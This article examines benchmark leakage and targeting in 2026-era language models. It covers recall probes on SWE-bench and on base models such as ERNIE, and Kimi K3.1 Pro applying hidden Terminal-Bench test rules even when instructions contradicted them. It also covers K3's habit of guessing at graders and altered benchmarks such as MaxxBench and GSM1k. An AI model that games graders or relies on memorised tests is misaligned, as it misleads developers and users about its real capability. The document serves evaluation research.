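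GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an `edit_only` parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did add it in version 4.1. OpenAI concludes that the model had information from Django's release notes. The model could have had this information without having seen SWE-bench, since the parameter is in the documentation for later versions of Django, but it still had an advantage over a programmer who had only the description and the old code.

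The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could solve any of them fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit, 80.9%, was below this limit, but a score below it can still include solutions to flawed problems, and 31 such solutions are worth 6.2 points. A score above 84% would be suspicious but would not prove exposure. OpenAI calls the flawed problems "extremely difficult or impossible" and accepts that some models might guess a name like `get_annotation`.

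To find out how widespread exposure was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 received the ID, the description, the gold patch and the tests, and had 15 turns to extract details from the target model. After each reply, it could rewrite the target's instructions, vary the question, or supply the first words of the target's answer (prefilling). A judge model then rated how much new information about the problem the target had produced that turn, from "none" to "strong". When the rating was strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much to the target. OpenAI staff also reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

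The published example from Gemini is the most convincing. The prompt gave the ID of a Django problem and asked for its description and the gold patch, which is the benchmark's reference fix. Gemini answered that Django's username check wrongly accepted names ending in a line break, and it produced the correct fix, which replaces one symbol in a regular expression. It also gave the right file name and line numbers, although nothing in the prompt mentioned usernames. However, the ID contains the number of the original pull request on GitHub, so Gemini could have learned all of this from GitHub rather than from a copy of the benchmark.

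GPT-5.2's example is weaker evidence of memorization than OpenAI suggests. The prompt gave part of the description, including the requirement that Django not query its database when the username is missing. GPT-5.2 added a condition that stops the program if either the username or the password is missing, which OpenAI calls "the exact gold patch". The condition does match, but GPT-5.2 put it too early, before the step where Django looks for the username under another field, such as an e-mail address, so software that relies on that step would stop working. The prompt had nearly given away the username check, so the evidence of memorization is mainly the password check.

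Claude Opus 4.5 recited four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy, along with the comment above them. The gold patch deletes these lines, but they were in Astropy's public code before the patch, and SWE-bench gives them to every model that attempts the problem. The recitation therefore shows that Opus 4.5 had trained on Astropy's code, but it is poor evidence that the model had seen the solution. The prompt had already revealed that the patch stopped an automatic conversion, which the four lines perform.

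OpenAI does not publish how many of the 500 problems each model could recite, so readers cannot use its audit to rank the three companies. It also gives no figures for its finding that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen. Its conclusion that rising scores "increasingly reflect" exposure therefore goes further than the published evidence. Anthropic later checked Claude Mythos Preview's answers to the same benchmark and reached the opposite conclusion about that model's improvement.

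The audit also cannot show that any company deliberately trained on the benchmark. Developers train on Django and Astropy because they want models that can work with popular software, and the repairs are part of those projects' public histories. Removing them all from the training data would mean withholding useful code. SWE-bench was always going to have this problem because its makers built the questions from those public repairs. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The same probe found fewer and milder cases there, and no model recited a complete gold patch.

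### Whole test sets in base models

The evidence of exposure is much stronger for two Chinese base models. Baidu released ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base on 5 November 2026. It compared the model with base models of similar size from DeepSeek, Tencent and Xiaomi and announced leading results in several areas, according to 智东西's Chinese news report on the launch, *280B总参数、14B激活！百度开源文心5.5 Flash Base，拿下同尺寸SOTA* (2026). *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, by Qin and colleagues, tested the same four models for leaked questions later that month.

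Researchers usually evaluate a base model by showing it a few solved examples followed by a test question. After answering, the model tends to continue the pattern with another question, so the testing software normally cuts it off. Qin and colleagues let the models continue on 20 benchmarks and compared the new questions with the rest of each test set. They excluded the solved examples and the question they had asked from the comparison because both were in the input.

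A test item counted as leaked only if the model wrote the complete question, any options or accompanying passage, and the reference answer together. Differences in capitalisation and spacing did not matter, but a paraphrase did not count. For HumanEval, the model had to reproduce the whole task description and the benchmark's own solution exactly, apart from spacing and capitals. A different program that worked equally well did not count, even if it differed only in a variable name.

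| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MMLU | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 6.9% |
| MATH-500 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Share of each test set that the base model wrote out in full, with answers*

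Some of the outputs are hard to explain unless the models were trained on the benchmark questions. After solving one HumanEval problem, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, including the original's misspelling "examble". MiMo reproduced the same misspelled problem. After a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, ERNIE produced the next 15 questions in the order of the test file, and 14 of them matched completely. The questions cover unrelated subjects such as fog, predators and oak trees, and their original ID numbers are out of sequence, so ERNIE could not have worked out the order from their content. It must have been trained on the benchmark's own file or a copy that kept the order, not just on web pages that quote individual questions.

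HumanEval+ has the same questions as HumanEval but stricter tests and, in many cases, different reference solutions. ERNIE recited 98.8% of the HumanEval+ questions but followed them with the HumanEval+ solution only 6.1% of the time, evidently because it had learned the solutions in the original HumanEval.

Strict matching still produces some false alarms. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of paired sentences that differ by a word and have opposite answers. A model that sees one sentence can often write the other, which is why all four models "leaked" between 12.6% and 14.4% of the test. Qin and colleagues say readers should not treat these matches as evidence. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about the same passage, many about scores in American football games. The models reproduced 2% to 3% of DROP items, but some of these may be lucky guesses by a model that copied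 the passage from its input and added a typical question.

The strict rule also misses real exposure. If matching the question alone counts, the leaked share of HumanEval rises from 9.1% to 22.0% for DeepSeek's model and from 6.7% to 18.9% for Tencent's. Even where the table shows a zero, the training data may contain benchmark material that this probe didn't find.

Baidu says in *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* (2026) that the released weights come from the end of pre-training, before any later stage. If so, the test items were somewhere in the 33.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of its pre-training data. HumanEval could easily have been included by accident, since there are many copies of it on GitHub. It is harder to explain why Baidu's model recited most of OpenBookQA when none of its three rivals recited a complete item. Baidu may have filtered its web pages less thoroughly, someone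 may have added a collection of question-and-answer datasets without removing the test sets, or the test items may have been included deliberately. The recitations are consistent with all of these explanations, and Baidu does not appear to have replied publicly.

The leak also affects researchers who build on the model. Baidu offers it as a "clean research baseline" for comparing training methods, meaning a single version with no later training. If a researcher gives the model extra training in arithmetic and its GSM8K score rises, the training may have improved the model's arithmetic or only made it better at retrieving answers it had already memorised.

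Outsiders can run this test only on base models they can download or use directly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base versions of their leading models, so the results do not show whether those companies' pre-training was cleaner than Baidu's.

### What the Anti-Hack score measures

Qin and colleagues also tried to estimate how much leaked questions raised the models' scores. Their "Anti-Hack" score counts every leaked item as wrong but keeps it in the total. Under this scoring, ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. MiMo's average fell from 80.0 to 75.0, and the other two models lost less than 1.5 points each.

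The researchers marked 80.1% of the GSM8K items wrong in advance, so the highest score ERNIE could have received was 19.9%. Its score dropped from 91.2% to 17.2%, which means it solved about 86% (17.2 / 19.9) of the questions that still counted. The same calculation for other benchmarks gives the following results.

| Benchmark | ERNIE's original score | Anti-Hack score | Success on leaked items | Success on remaining items |
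|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 17.2% | 92% | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 14.2% | 99% | 97% |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 32.8% | 76% | 50% |
| HumanEval | 100% | 3.7% | 100% | 100% (6 problems) |

If the questions that did not leak are typical of the whole test, ERNIE would have scored about 86% on GSM8K without the leak, and the leaked questions would have added about 5 points. On OpenBookQA they would have added only about one point, because the test is easy for a model of this size. The leak seems to have mattered most on the science questions of GPQA-Main. ERNIE answered half of the questions that did not leak correctly, slightly less than the 50.9% that the DeepSeek and Xiaomi models scored on the full test. Its published eight-point lead may therefore come entirely from leaked questions.

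These estimates are rough because the remaining questions may be easier or harder than the leaked ones. ERNIE may also have trained on the remaining questions without being able to recite them, which would make its success rate on them too high as well. The HumanEval figure is based on six problems, too few to be useful here. On GSM8K, ERNIE failed about 8% of the questions whose answers it could recite in the other experiment, so a model that has memorised an answer does not always use it.

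The Anti-Hack score is best understood as a lower bound on what a model would have scored without having seen the leaked questions, because it assumes the model would have solved none of them. The score depends on the matching rule. ERNIE's Anti-Hack score on HumanEval+ is 78.7% if a match requires the reference solution, but 1.2% if matching the question is enough. Questions wrongly flagged as leaked also lower the score. WinoGrande's paired sentences, for example, account for about a third of the small drop in the score of DeepSeek's model.

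ERNIE's fall to last place is therefore no reason to think it is the weakest of the four models. Excluding WinoGrande, the strict rule found less than 5% leakage for every model on 11 benchmarks. ERNIE's original scores on these average 83.7, compared with 80.7 for MiMo, 80.6 for Hy3-preview and 79.5 for DeepSeek's model. Undetected exposure could have raised ERNIE's scores there too, but on this evidence Baidu's ERNIE is probably a good model, though not as good as its published scores suggest.

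### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Terminal-Bench's hidden rules

Agent benchmarks also contain test scripts that a model can recite. A Terminal-Bench task is a folder with an instruction, a computer environment and a test script, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. The agent works from the instruction and should not see the script. But developers who obtain the folder also have the script, so it can still end up in training data.

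On 3 November 2026, Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker of R40 Research published a report on Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they found that in 23.3% of its attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks, the model stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests and treated them as part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did so.

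Terminal-Bench matters to Moonshot's reputation. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, almost level with Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4% and well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2%. Version 4.0 was a recent revision that corrected faulty tasks and removed those that had become too easy.

Comparing K3.1 Pro with K3, the model Moonshot built it from, helps show when it was exposed to the test's rules. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's statement that the new model received much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. According to 问舟, Moonshot also replaced some of the model's attention layers, which relate words in a text to one another, but that change alone would not teach a model the rules of a particular test. If K3 did not know the rules, K3.1 Pro most likely learned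 them in the training that followed.

K3.1 Pro could in principle have guessed the rules. Experienced programmers often anticipate requirements that a client forgot to mention, and a model trained on many automatically graded tasks might learn to do the same. K3 already had a related habit. In July 2026, the biotechnology software company LatchBio reviewed 2,544 of K3's attempts at biology tasks. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* describes K3 spending much of its effort trying to work out what a "grader" wanted, sometimes when no grader existed. The habit looks like a result of benchmark targeting, or of heavy training on graded tasks in general, and could have developed without leaked tests. But K3 did not state Terminal-Bench's hidden rules, so the habit alone does not explain K3.1 Pro's behaviour.

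In a more direct check, Schaeffer and Räuker also edited task files so that the instructions contradicted a hidden rule. K3.1 Pro still applied the hidden rule, although a model that was guessing what a reasonable client wanted would have followed the edited instructions. The check resembles MaxxBench, a benchmark that alters familiar coding tasks, but it tests whether a model remembers one particular rule rather than whether its score falls overall.

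Qin and colleagues repeated the search for hidden rules on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. A judge model checked whether the agent stated rules that were in the hidden tests but not in the instructions or in anything it had read while working. K3.1 Pro stated such rules in 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%), and K3 did so in 1 of 63. If both models were equally likely to state such rules, a difference this large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The rate for K3.1 Pro is lower than the 23.3% in the original search, but that figure counts attempts rather than tasks.

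In a second version of the experiment, the researchers prefilled the start of the model's reasoning so that it would list the instructions it had received. K3.1 Pro included hidden rules for 34 of 66 tasks and K3 for 6 of 66. Prefilling encourages a model to produce a list even when it has few instructions to include, and some of the items it invents will match a hidden rule by luck. K3's 9% roughly estimates how often this happens, unless K3 had also seen some of the tests. The gap between the two models is therefore more informative than K3.1 Pro's 52% alone.

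The examples vary in strength. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying how high or low each voice may go. K3.1 Pro listed all four vocal ranges from the hidden test. Music textbooks give standard ranges for soprano, alto, tenor and bass, so a model trained on them could have come close without seeing the test, though textbooks differ by a note or two. An example from a task on radioactivity in food is harder to explain without exposure to the test. K3.1 Pro considered an additional correction to its calculation and had a physical reason for making it, but left it out because its instructions supposedly prohibited it. The task contained no such prohibition, and the resulting answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepted.

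Neither study measures how much recalling these rules raised K3.1 Pro's score. If the model passed all nine tasks in which it stated a hidden rule while working, and would have failed all nine without recall, then recall added 14 points on that set of 63 tasks. The real contribution could be much smaller, since the model might have passed some of the nine without recall and failed others despite it. It could also be larger, because a model can follow a remembered rule without writing it down. K3.1 Pro leads GPT-6 Astra by 7.5 points, so its place in the ranking could depend on how much recall contributed.

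It is also unknown how the model learned the rules. Moonshot does not appear to have responded publicly to the finding, and Maier describes its announcement of K3.1 Pro as a launch post, not a technical report. Moonshot may have trained the model on text that included the test scripts. It may instead have used Terminal-Bench tasks, or close copies of them, for reinforcement learning, and the model could then have learned the rules from rewards without ever reading the scripts. Such copies do circulate, since NVIDIA found lightly edited Terminal-Bench tasks among its own reinforcement-learning prompts.

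## How scores change on new and altered tests

Recall probes detect exposure only when a model repeats what it has memorised. Researchers can also look for exposure by writing a new version of a known benchmark, or altering its questions, and running the same models on both versions. A model should do worse on the new version if it relied on memorised answers or if its training suited only the form of the old questions.

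The drop alone proves little, because the new version may simply be harder. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that cannot have seen the old questions, such as people, or a model that was finished before the benchmark came out. The estimate is then

excess drop = (model's old score − model's new score) − (group's old score − group's new score).

Suppose a model's score falls from 90% on the original test to 80% on the new version, while the score of people who have seen neither falls from 92% to 88%. Harder questions account for four points of the model's ten-point drop but don't explain the other six.

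The subtraction assumes that extra difficulty lowers both sides' scores by the same number of points. That is doubtful when the starting scores are far apart, and false when one score is too close to zero to fall much. *RealSWE* (2026), which rewrites coding tasks as more realistic user requests, had this problem with DeepSWE, a hard coding benchmark. Only 19 of DeepSWE's tasks were suitable, and the best of the study's four models solved none of them even in the original wording.

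The meaning of an excess drop also depends on how much the new test differs from the old one. New questions in the same style can reveal memorised answers, but they tend to miss benchmark targeting, because practice on similar questions helps with the new ones too. To detect targeting, researchers have to change the format or the kind of task, which makes it harder to keep the difficulty constant. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats a drop on either fresh or altered variants as a sign of benchmaxxing, which seems right for altered tasks but less so for new questions in the same style.

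### GSM1k, a replica of an arithmetic test

The best-known replica is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic word problems in the style of GSM8K. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote all the problems without help from a language model. The researchers matched them to GSM8K by the number of steps in the solution, the size of the answers and how often people could solve them. They also showed annotators four problems from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and asked which was the odd one out. The annotators were right about 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Scale AI kept the new problems private at first so that nobody could train on them.

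The largest drops were about 8 points. Several model families, including Mistral's and Microsoft's Phi, did worse on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. For a model that solves 90% of the problems, the difference between its scores on the old and new problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance could easily explain a one-point drop but is very unlikely to explain an 8-point drop.

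Zhang and colleagues also compared each model's drop in score with the probability it assigned to the text of GSM8K's questions. Models that assigned a higher probability tended to drop further, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. Memorisation therefore seems to explain part of the drop, but this relationship leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The researchers suggested that developers might also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or chosen checkpoints by their GSM8K scores.

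Even the overfitted models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2 lost about six points on the new problems but still solved more than half of them.

The leading models may have done well because their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data more carefully, or because the models were strong enough that a leak made little difference. The GSM1k results do not show which explanation is correct, and a 2024 result about arithmetic does not show what the same companies do with coding tests now.

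A lab may have targeted a benchmark even if its models' scores do not drop on a new test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues traced newer models' lead on GSM8K largely to extra mathematics training, which should help just as much on GSM1k.

### Small variations on simple questions

Researchers can also test models on many versions of a single question. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) uses simple problems, the best known of which states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters, so changing the numbers does not change the problem's structure or difficulty. Models' success rates still varied widely between versions. Models trained to reason at length before answering did much better, but their results also fluctuated strongly.

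Nezhurina et al. suggest that leaked test sets may be one reason the same models look so capable on standard benchmarks. The fluctuations between equivalent questions are weaker evidence of this than the score drops on GSM1k, since a model may fail on particular numbers or wording for reasons unrelated to a leak. When success varies this much, a single altered version of a test can make a model look overfitted, or not, by luck.

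A stricter score that counts a question as solved only if the model answers every variant correctly would be lower than the ordinary score even without memorisation. For example, a model with an independent 97% chance of answering each variant correctly has an 86% chance of answering five out of five correctly (0.97⁵). This drop reflects the model's reliability and is not, on its own, evidence of a leak.

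### Replacements for SWE-bench Verified

The largest natural experiment with new tests has been in coding. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of faulty tasks and leaked reference solutions, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Pro's 731 public tasks also come from the histories of software projects, but the tasks are longer and the projects more complex. The top score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

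OpenAI then audited Pro and withdrew its recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first used the instructions, tests and models' attempts to flag 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the code investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, which left 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) classed as broken. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated the share at about 30%. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

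Most of the faults resemble those in Verified. Some tests require details that the instructions omit, and some instructions point towards the wrong behaviour. A different fault favours the model: some tests check too little and accept incomplete solutions. This was the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents.

These figures allow a rough check that OpenAI does not make. Excluding the lenient tasks, 23% to 25% of the benchmark has faults that can reject a correct solution. A model that failed all of those tasks and passed everything else would score between 75% and 77%. The best score is 80.3%, so that model must have passed at least about 26 faulty tasks. It may have guessed well, or its correct solutions may often have passed despite the faults, since an overly strict test rejects many correct solutions but not all of them. It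 may also have recalled the answers. OpenAI's February probe had found fewer and milder signs of recall for Pro than for Verified, and the later audit examined task quality, not recall.

Faults on this scale make a drop from Verified to Pro nearly useless as evidence of exposure, because unfair tests also lower the scores of models that were never exposed to the benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that each leaderboard publish an audit trail containing audit results, the hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be especially helpful here because it would show whether a model keeps its lead on the tasks that work properly.

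Datacurve wrote all 113 tasks in its DeepSWE benchmark from scratch for 91 active open-source projects and never submitted the solutions to those projects, according to Epoch AI's description of the benchmark. A model therefore cannot learn the solutions from the projects' public histories, as it could with Verified and Pro. Datacurve also wrote the grading programs by hand to check what the software does, so they should accept any solution that works. Agents have no internet access during the test.

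VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* compared the same models' scores on Pro and DeepSWE in May 2026. The scores fell within a 30-point range on Pro but a 70-point range on DeepSWE. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led on DeepSWE with 70%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 56% and Claude Opus 4.7 with 54%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE. VentureBeat thought this suggested that some mid-range models had been scoring too high on easier tests that may have leaked.

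Longer tasks could also explain Haiku's collapse. *SWE-Touch*, a 2026 benchmark in which a user edits the code while the agent is working, includes 25 tasks each from Pro and DeepSWE. According to *SWE-Touch* (2026), the size of the reference solutions differs enormously:

| Benchmark | Lines changed, on average | Files changed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 1.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro (25 tasks) | 361 | 5.4 |
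| DeepSWE (25 tasks) | 730 | 7.2 |

Suppose a DeepSWE task consisted of four parts, each as hard as a whole Pro task. A model that succeeds at each part 39% of the time would complete all four only 2% of the time (0.39⁴), even if it had never seen a leaked answer.

At the top of the ranking, difficulty is a poor explanation for the wider spread. If Haiku's 39% was part of the 30-point range on Pro, no model there scored above about 69%, so GPT-5.5 did not score lower on the test with much longer tasks. The wider spread may instead come from Pro's broken tasks, which hold down the scores of strong models. A benchmark with fairer grading would let those models pull ahead. Leaks in Pro may also have contributed, but they aren't needed to explain the results at either end of the ranking.

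In October 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, replaced its FrontierCode benchmark with a new version. The benchmark tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) gives the scores of six models on versions 1.1 and 2.0.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
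| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |

All six models started within eight points of each other, which makes the comparison fairer than the one between Pro and DeepSWE. SWE-2, one of Cognition's own coding models, lost 17 points more than Opus 5.5 and fell from third place to last. A company that makes both a benchmark and a model can easily fit one to the other, perhaps without meaning to. To its credit, Cognition published the figures.

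However, the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines and 67% more files, and the grading is stricter. Models that do equally well on short tasks may differ widely on long ones. Opus 5.5 is also not a true comparison group, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what it trained on. The unequal drops are a reason to distrust the old ranking, but they do not show why it was wrong.

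### MaxxBench

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench in October 2026. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, they changed the requirements or starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks while keeping the tasks recognisable, and updated the reference solutions and tests to match. Many agents' scores fell sharply, even though some of the changes were small, such as requiring lower-case file names.

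Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for two models, using the same harness for the original and altered tasks. Each model attempted every original task four times and every altered task twice.

| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop in points | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 82% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 81% |

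If every attempt is treated as independent, each drop has a standard error of about 4 points, so luck is unlikely to explain either. The difference between the two drops is only 2.5 points, with a standard error of about 6. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that Moonshot fitted its model to DeepSWE more closely than DeepSeek did. K3.1 Pro also stated hidden rules from Terminal-Bench, but the fact that its drop was larger than DeepSeek's does not add to that evidence.

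Qin and colleagues conclude that frontier models may overfit to particular benchmarks. Their replication has no comparison group, so scores may instead have fallen because an added rule gives a model one more way to fail. To lose 13.3 points this way, DeepSeek's model would have to break the new rule in about 18% of the attempts that would otherwise have passed. That rate would be surprisingly high for a rule about file names, but quite possible for a task with different starting code.

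GPT-5.5 and the other models in VentureBeat's report are a suitable comparison group. They were already available when DeepSWE was new, so those versions cannot have trained on its tasks. If their scores also fell by around 14 points on MaxxBench, that would mean the altered tasks are harder, but if their scores held steady, there would be a strong case that newer models had overfitted.

The size of the drop also depends on the kind of alteration. *SWE-Touch* inserted three user edits at set points in each task and tested nine models. Their scores fell by an average of 4.9 points on the tasks from Pro and 3.4 points on those from DeepSWE. With 25 tasks from each benchmark, the difference between these averages is too small to show which benchmark the models know better. The modest drops suggest that agents can cope with changes to the code while they work, which would be difficult for a model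 merely reproducing a remembered solution.

The scores on altered tasks also limit how much of Moonshot's improvement targeting can explain. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6 scored 24% on DeepSWE in May 2026, and K3.1 Pro solved 68% of the altered tasks a few months later. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different harnesses and slightly different sets of tasks. But even if familiarity with DeepSWE caused the entire 15.8-point drop, most of Moonshot's improvement would remain.

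### Problems newer than the model

Testers can use release dates to compare a model's scores on older and newer problems without rewriting any of them. LiveCodeBench keeps adding problems from programming competitions and records when each one came out (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-LCB*). A tester can then score a model only on problems that appeared after its training ended. A sudden fall in accuracy around that date suggests that the model had seen the older problems or discussions of them.

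Naman Jain and colleagues, who introduced LiveCodeBench in 2024, found that the accuracy of DeepSeek's coding models of the time dropped sharply on problems that the website LeetCode published from September 2023 onwards. The accuracy of most other models stayed comparatively level. If the newer problems had been harder, the other models' scores should have dropped too.

SWE-rebench applies the same idea to software repair by drawing on recent GitHub issues. Its results show how easily a comparison between an old test and a new one can mislead. Gemini 3 Flash scores 57.6% on SWE-rebench, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 37.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, they scored 75.8% and 71.4%, according to figures that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. Gemini's score is thus 18.2 points lower on the new test and Kimi's is 33.5 points lower, which looks like strong evidence that Kimi K2.5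 owed much of its Verified score to leaks or targeting.

The runs differed, though. The Verified scores come from models on a high reasoning setting, while SWE-rebench describes K2.5 as the variant without "thinking" and contrasts its result with the 43.8% scored by the older Kimi K2 Thinking. K2.5 may therefore have lost points on SWE-rebench because it reasoned less. The two SWE-rebench scores also appear to come from different monthly editions, with different problems. A fair comparison would need the same settings on both benchmarks and the same set of new problems for both models.

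Testing a model on problems published after its training ended has limits, even when testers do it well. Developers do not always state when training ended, and post-training can continue long after the last web pages went into pre-training. New competition problems often resemble old ones, so a model that practised on thousands of past problems will do well on new ones too. Once a new problem is published, it may end up in the next model's training data. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, avoid this by keeping some of their questions secret.

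### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. The finding concerns the usefulness of the code and provides little evidence about whether anyone trained on the benchmark, though people often cite the study in arguments about inflated coding scores.

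Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 fixes for 95 problems, written by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and did not know whether a person or a model had written any given fix. The projects had accepted all of these human fixes years before, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so 34% approval became an adjusted score of 50%.

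The human fixes serve the same purpose as the comparison group in an altered test. Before adjusting for them, approval rates were on average 35 points below the test scores; afterward, the gap was 24 points.

Maintainers rejected some fixes because they did not solve the problem or broke other code. They rejected others for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the automatic tests do not measure. A model that had never encountered SWE-bench could write working but untidy code and show the same gap. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after review. METR expects that better prompting could remove many of the problems.

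If developers were increasingly tuning models to the tests, test scores should rise faster than approval rates. In the study, scores rose 9.6 points a year faster, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap may be widening, but the data are also compatible with no change.

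### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

The main evidence against narrow targeting is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, including those that test quite different abilities. If a developer raised its score on one test by studying that test's peculiarities, its other scores should stay the same.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI examined this pattern in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the few dimensions along which models differ most. The largest dimension was general capability, and models that ranked high on it did better on nearly every kind of benchmark. The second separated models that were good at agent tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. Burnham called it "Claudiness" because Anthropic's models stood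 out on it. Differences in what companies choose to train for therefore show up in the scores, but they are smaller than the differences in general capability.

A developer could in principle produce the general pattern by targeting dozens of benchmarks at once, and Lambert's estimate that labs track about 50 of them makes this more plausible. But preparing a model for 50 varied tests of mathematics, science, coding and computer use requires teaching it a great deal, so targeting becomes more like ordinary training as the number of benchmarks grows.

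High correlations also leave more room for targeting than they seem to. Suppose that models' true success rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, because the comparison includes everything from small old models to the newest large ones. Suppose also that targeting adds a bonus to each score, which varies independently between models and benchmarks with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between two benchmarks would then be

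25² / (25² + 5²) = 625 / 650 = 0.96.

Few people looking at this figure would suspect that targeting affected the scores. Among the leading models alone, however, true success rates might have a standard deviation of 3 points. With the same bonuses, the correlation falls to 9 / (9 + 25), or 0.26, and the ranking depends more on targeting than on ability. In the same set of models, the large gains over several years can therefore be mostly real even if a lead of a few points over a close rival comes from preparation for the test.

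## Benchmarks with withheld questions: ARC-AGI and FrontierMath

A developer cannot train on questions it has never had, so if a benchmark's makers keep the test set private, a high score is unlikely to come from memorised answers. A lab can still target the test by practising on similar material or building a harness around it. ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles, and FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, both include withheld questions, although in neither case are all the questions hidden from every lab.

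### What a lab can learn from each set

The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI, sorts its tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks. The published scores of the leading labs' models come from the semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize has to send to a company's servers to test its commercial model. ARC Prize requires the company to agree not to retain these tasks, but acknowledges in its testing policy that some may leak over time. Only a few trusted parties handle the fully private tasks, which ARC Prize uses to decide a prize competition.

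A lab can learn the format and the kinds of rule to expect from the public tasks, and it can produce as many similar tasks as it likes. It normally receives only a score on the semi-private set. If 120 tasks each count as solved or failed, there are 121 possible scores, which carry at most about 7 bits of information (log₂ 121), far too little to reveal the answers. A lab that could submit hundreds of versions of a model and keep the best would gain more, so ARC Prize tells companies not to treat its evaluations as a development tool. Labs see none of the questions in the private set, but practice on the public tasks still helps if the private tasks resemble them.

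### o3 and the public training set

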